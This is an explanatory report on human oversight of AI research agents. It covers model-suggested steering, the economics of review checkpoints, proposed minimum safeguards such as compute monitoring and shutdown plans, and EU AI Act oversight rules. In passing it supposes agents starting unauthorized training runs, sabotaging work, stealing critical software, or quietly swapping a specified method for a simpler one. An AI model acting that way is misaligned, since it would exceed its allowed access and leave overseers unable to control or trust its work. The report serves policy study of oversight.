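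Steering still takes people's time, and a person in charge of many agents could spend all day answering them. People can also steer badly. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had sent a session on what turned out to be a detour. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended rated the next step suggested by the model Mythos Preview above the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Replacing the researcher would therefore help at some moments and hurt at others, and nobody knows in advance which are which. Showing the researcher a model's suggestion might capture some of the benefit while leaving the decision to the researcher.

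Whether a checkpoint saves money depends heavily on the cost of the run. Suppose a third of runs go wrong, and an hour of review costing $100 catches half of those before they have used much of their budget. On a $3,000 run, roughly the model budget in the shadow evaluations, the expected saving is close to

1/3 × 1/2 × $3,000 = $500.

On a run that costs a dollar, like those in the economics experiment, it is about 17 cents, so the argument for a checkpoint has to rest on the harm a wrong result would do to people who rely on it. Both arguments apply to a long run that leads to a medical or safety decision, and an hour's delay seems worth accepting there.

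### What rules require of developers

Outside rules could preserve some human control when competition pushes companies to drop it. In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. They held a workshop with 20 participants from several countries and proposed four minimum measures, linked to two thresholds.

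A company reaches one threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, so that losing them would reduce productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring, limits on the computing power for each experiment, and a plan for restricting agents or shutting them down.

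The other threshold concerns agents that could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help or extra computing power. By that point, companies should quickly tell their governments about serious new risks and have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

Requiring understanding is stricter than requiring approval, because a manager who approved a training run without understanding it would not meet the standard. In this respect, the requirement resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Clymer and colleagues also say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The HackBench results support that caution, but the volume of work that agents produce will make the rule hard to follow.

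These measures mainly target sabotage, theft and dangerous capabilities. An agent that replaced a tree search with a simpler method, while staying within its computing budget, would probably not trigger any of them. The proposals also have no legal force, and Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as non-binding communication tools.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products.

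These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, Article 14 will rarely apply to a research pipeline. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. If a company runs an overnight search to develop a hiring tool, Article 14 covers the finished tool but not the search. The company must still document the tool's key design choices and the reasons for them, so if an agent made those choices, the company will need records detailed enough to explain them.
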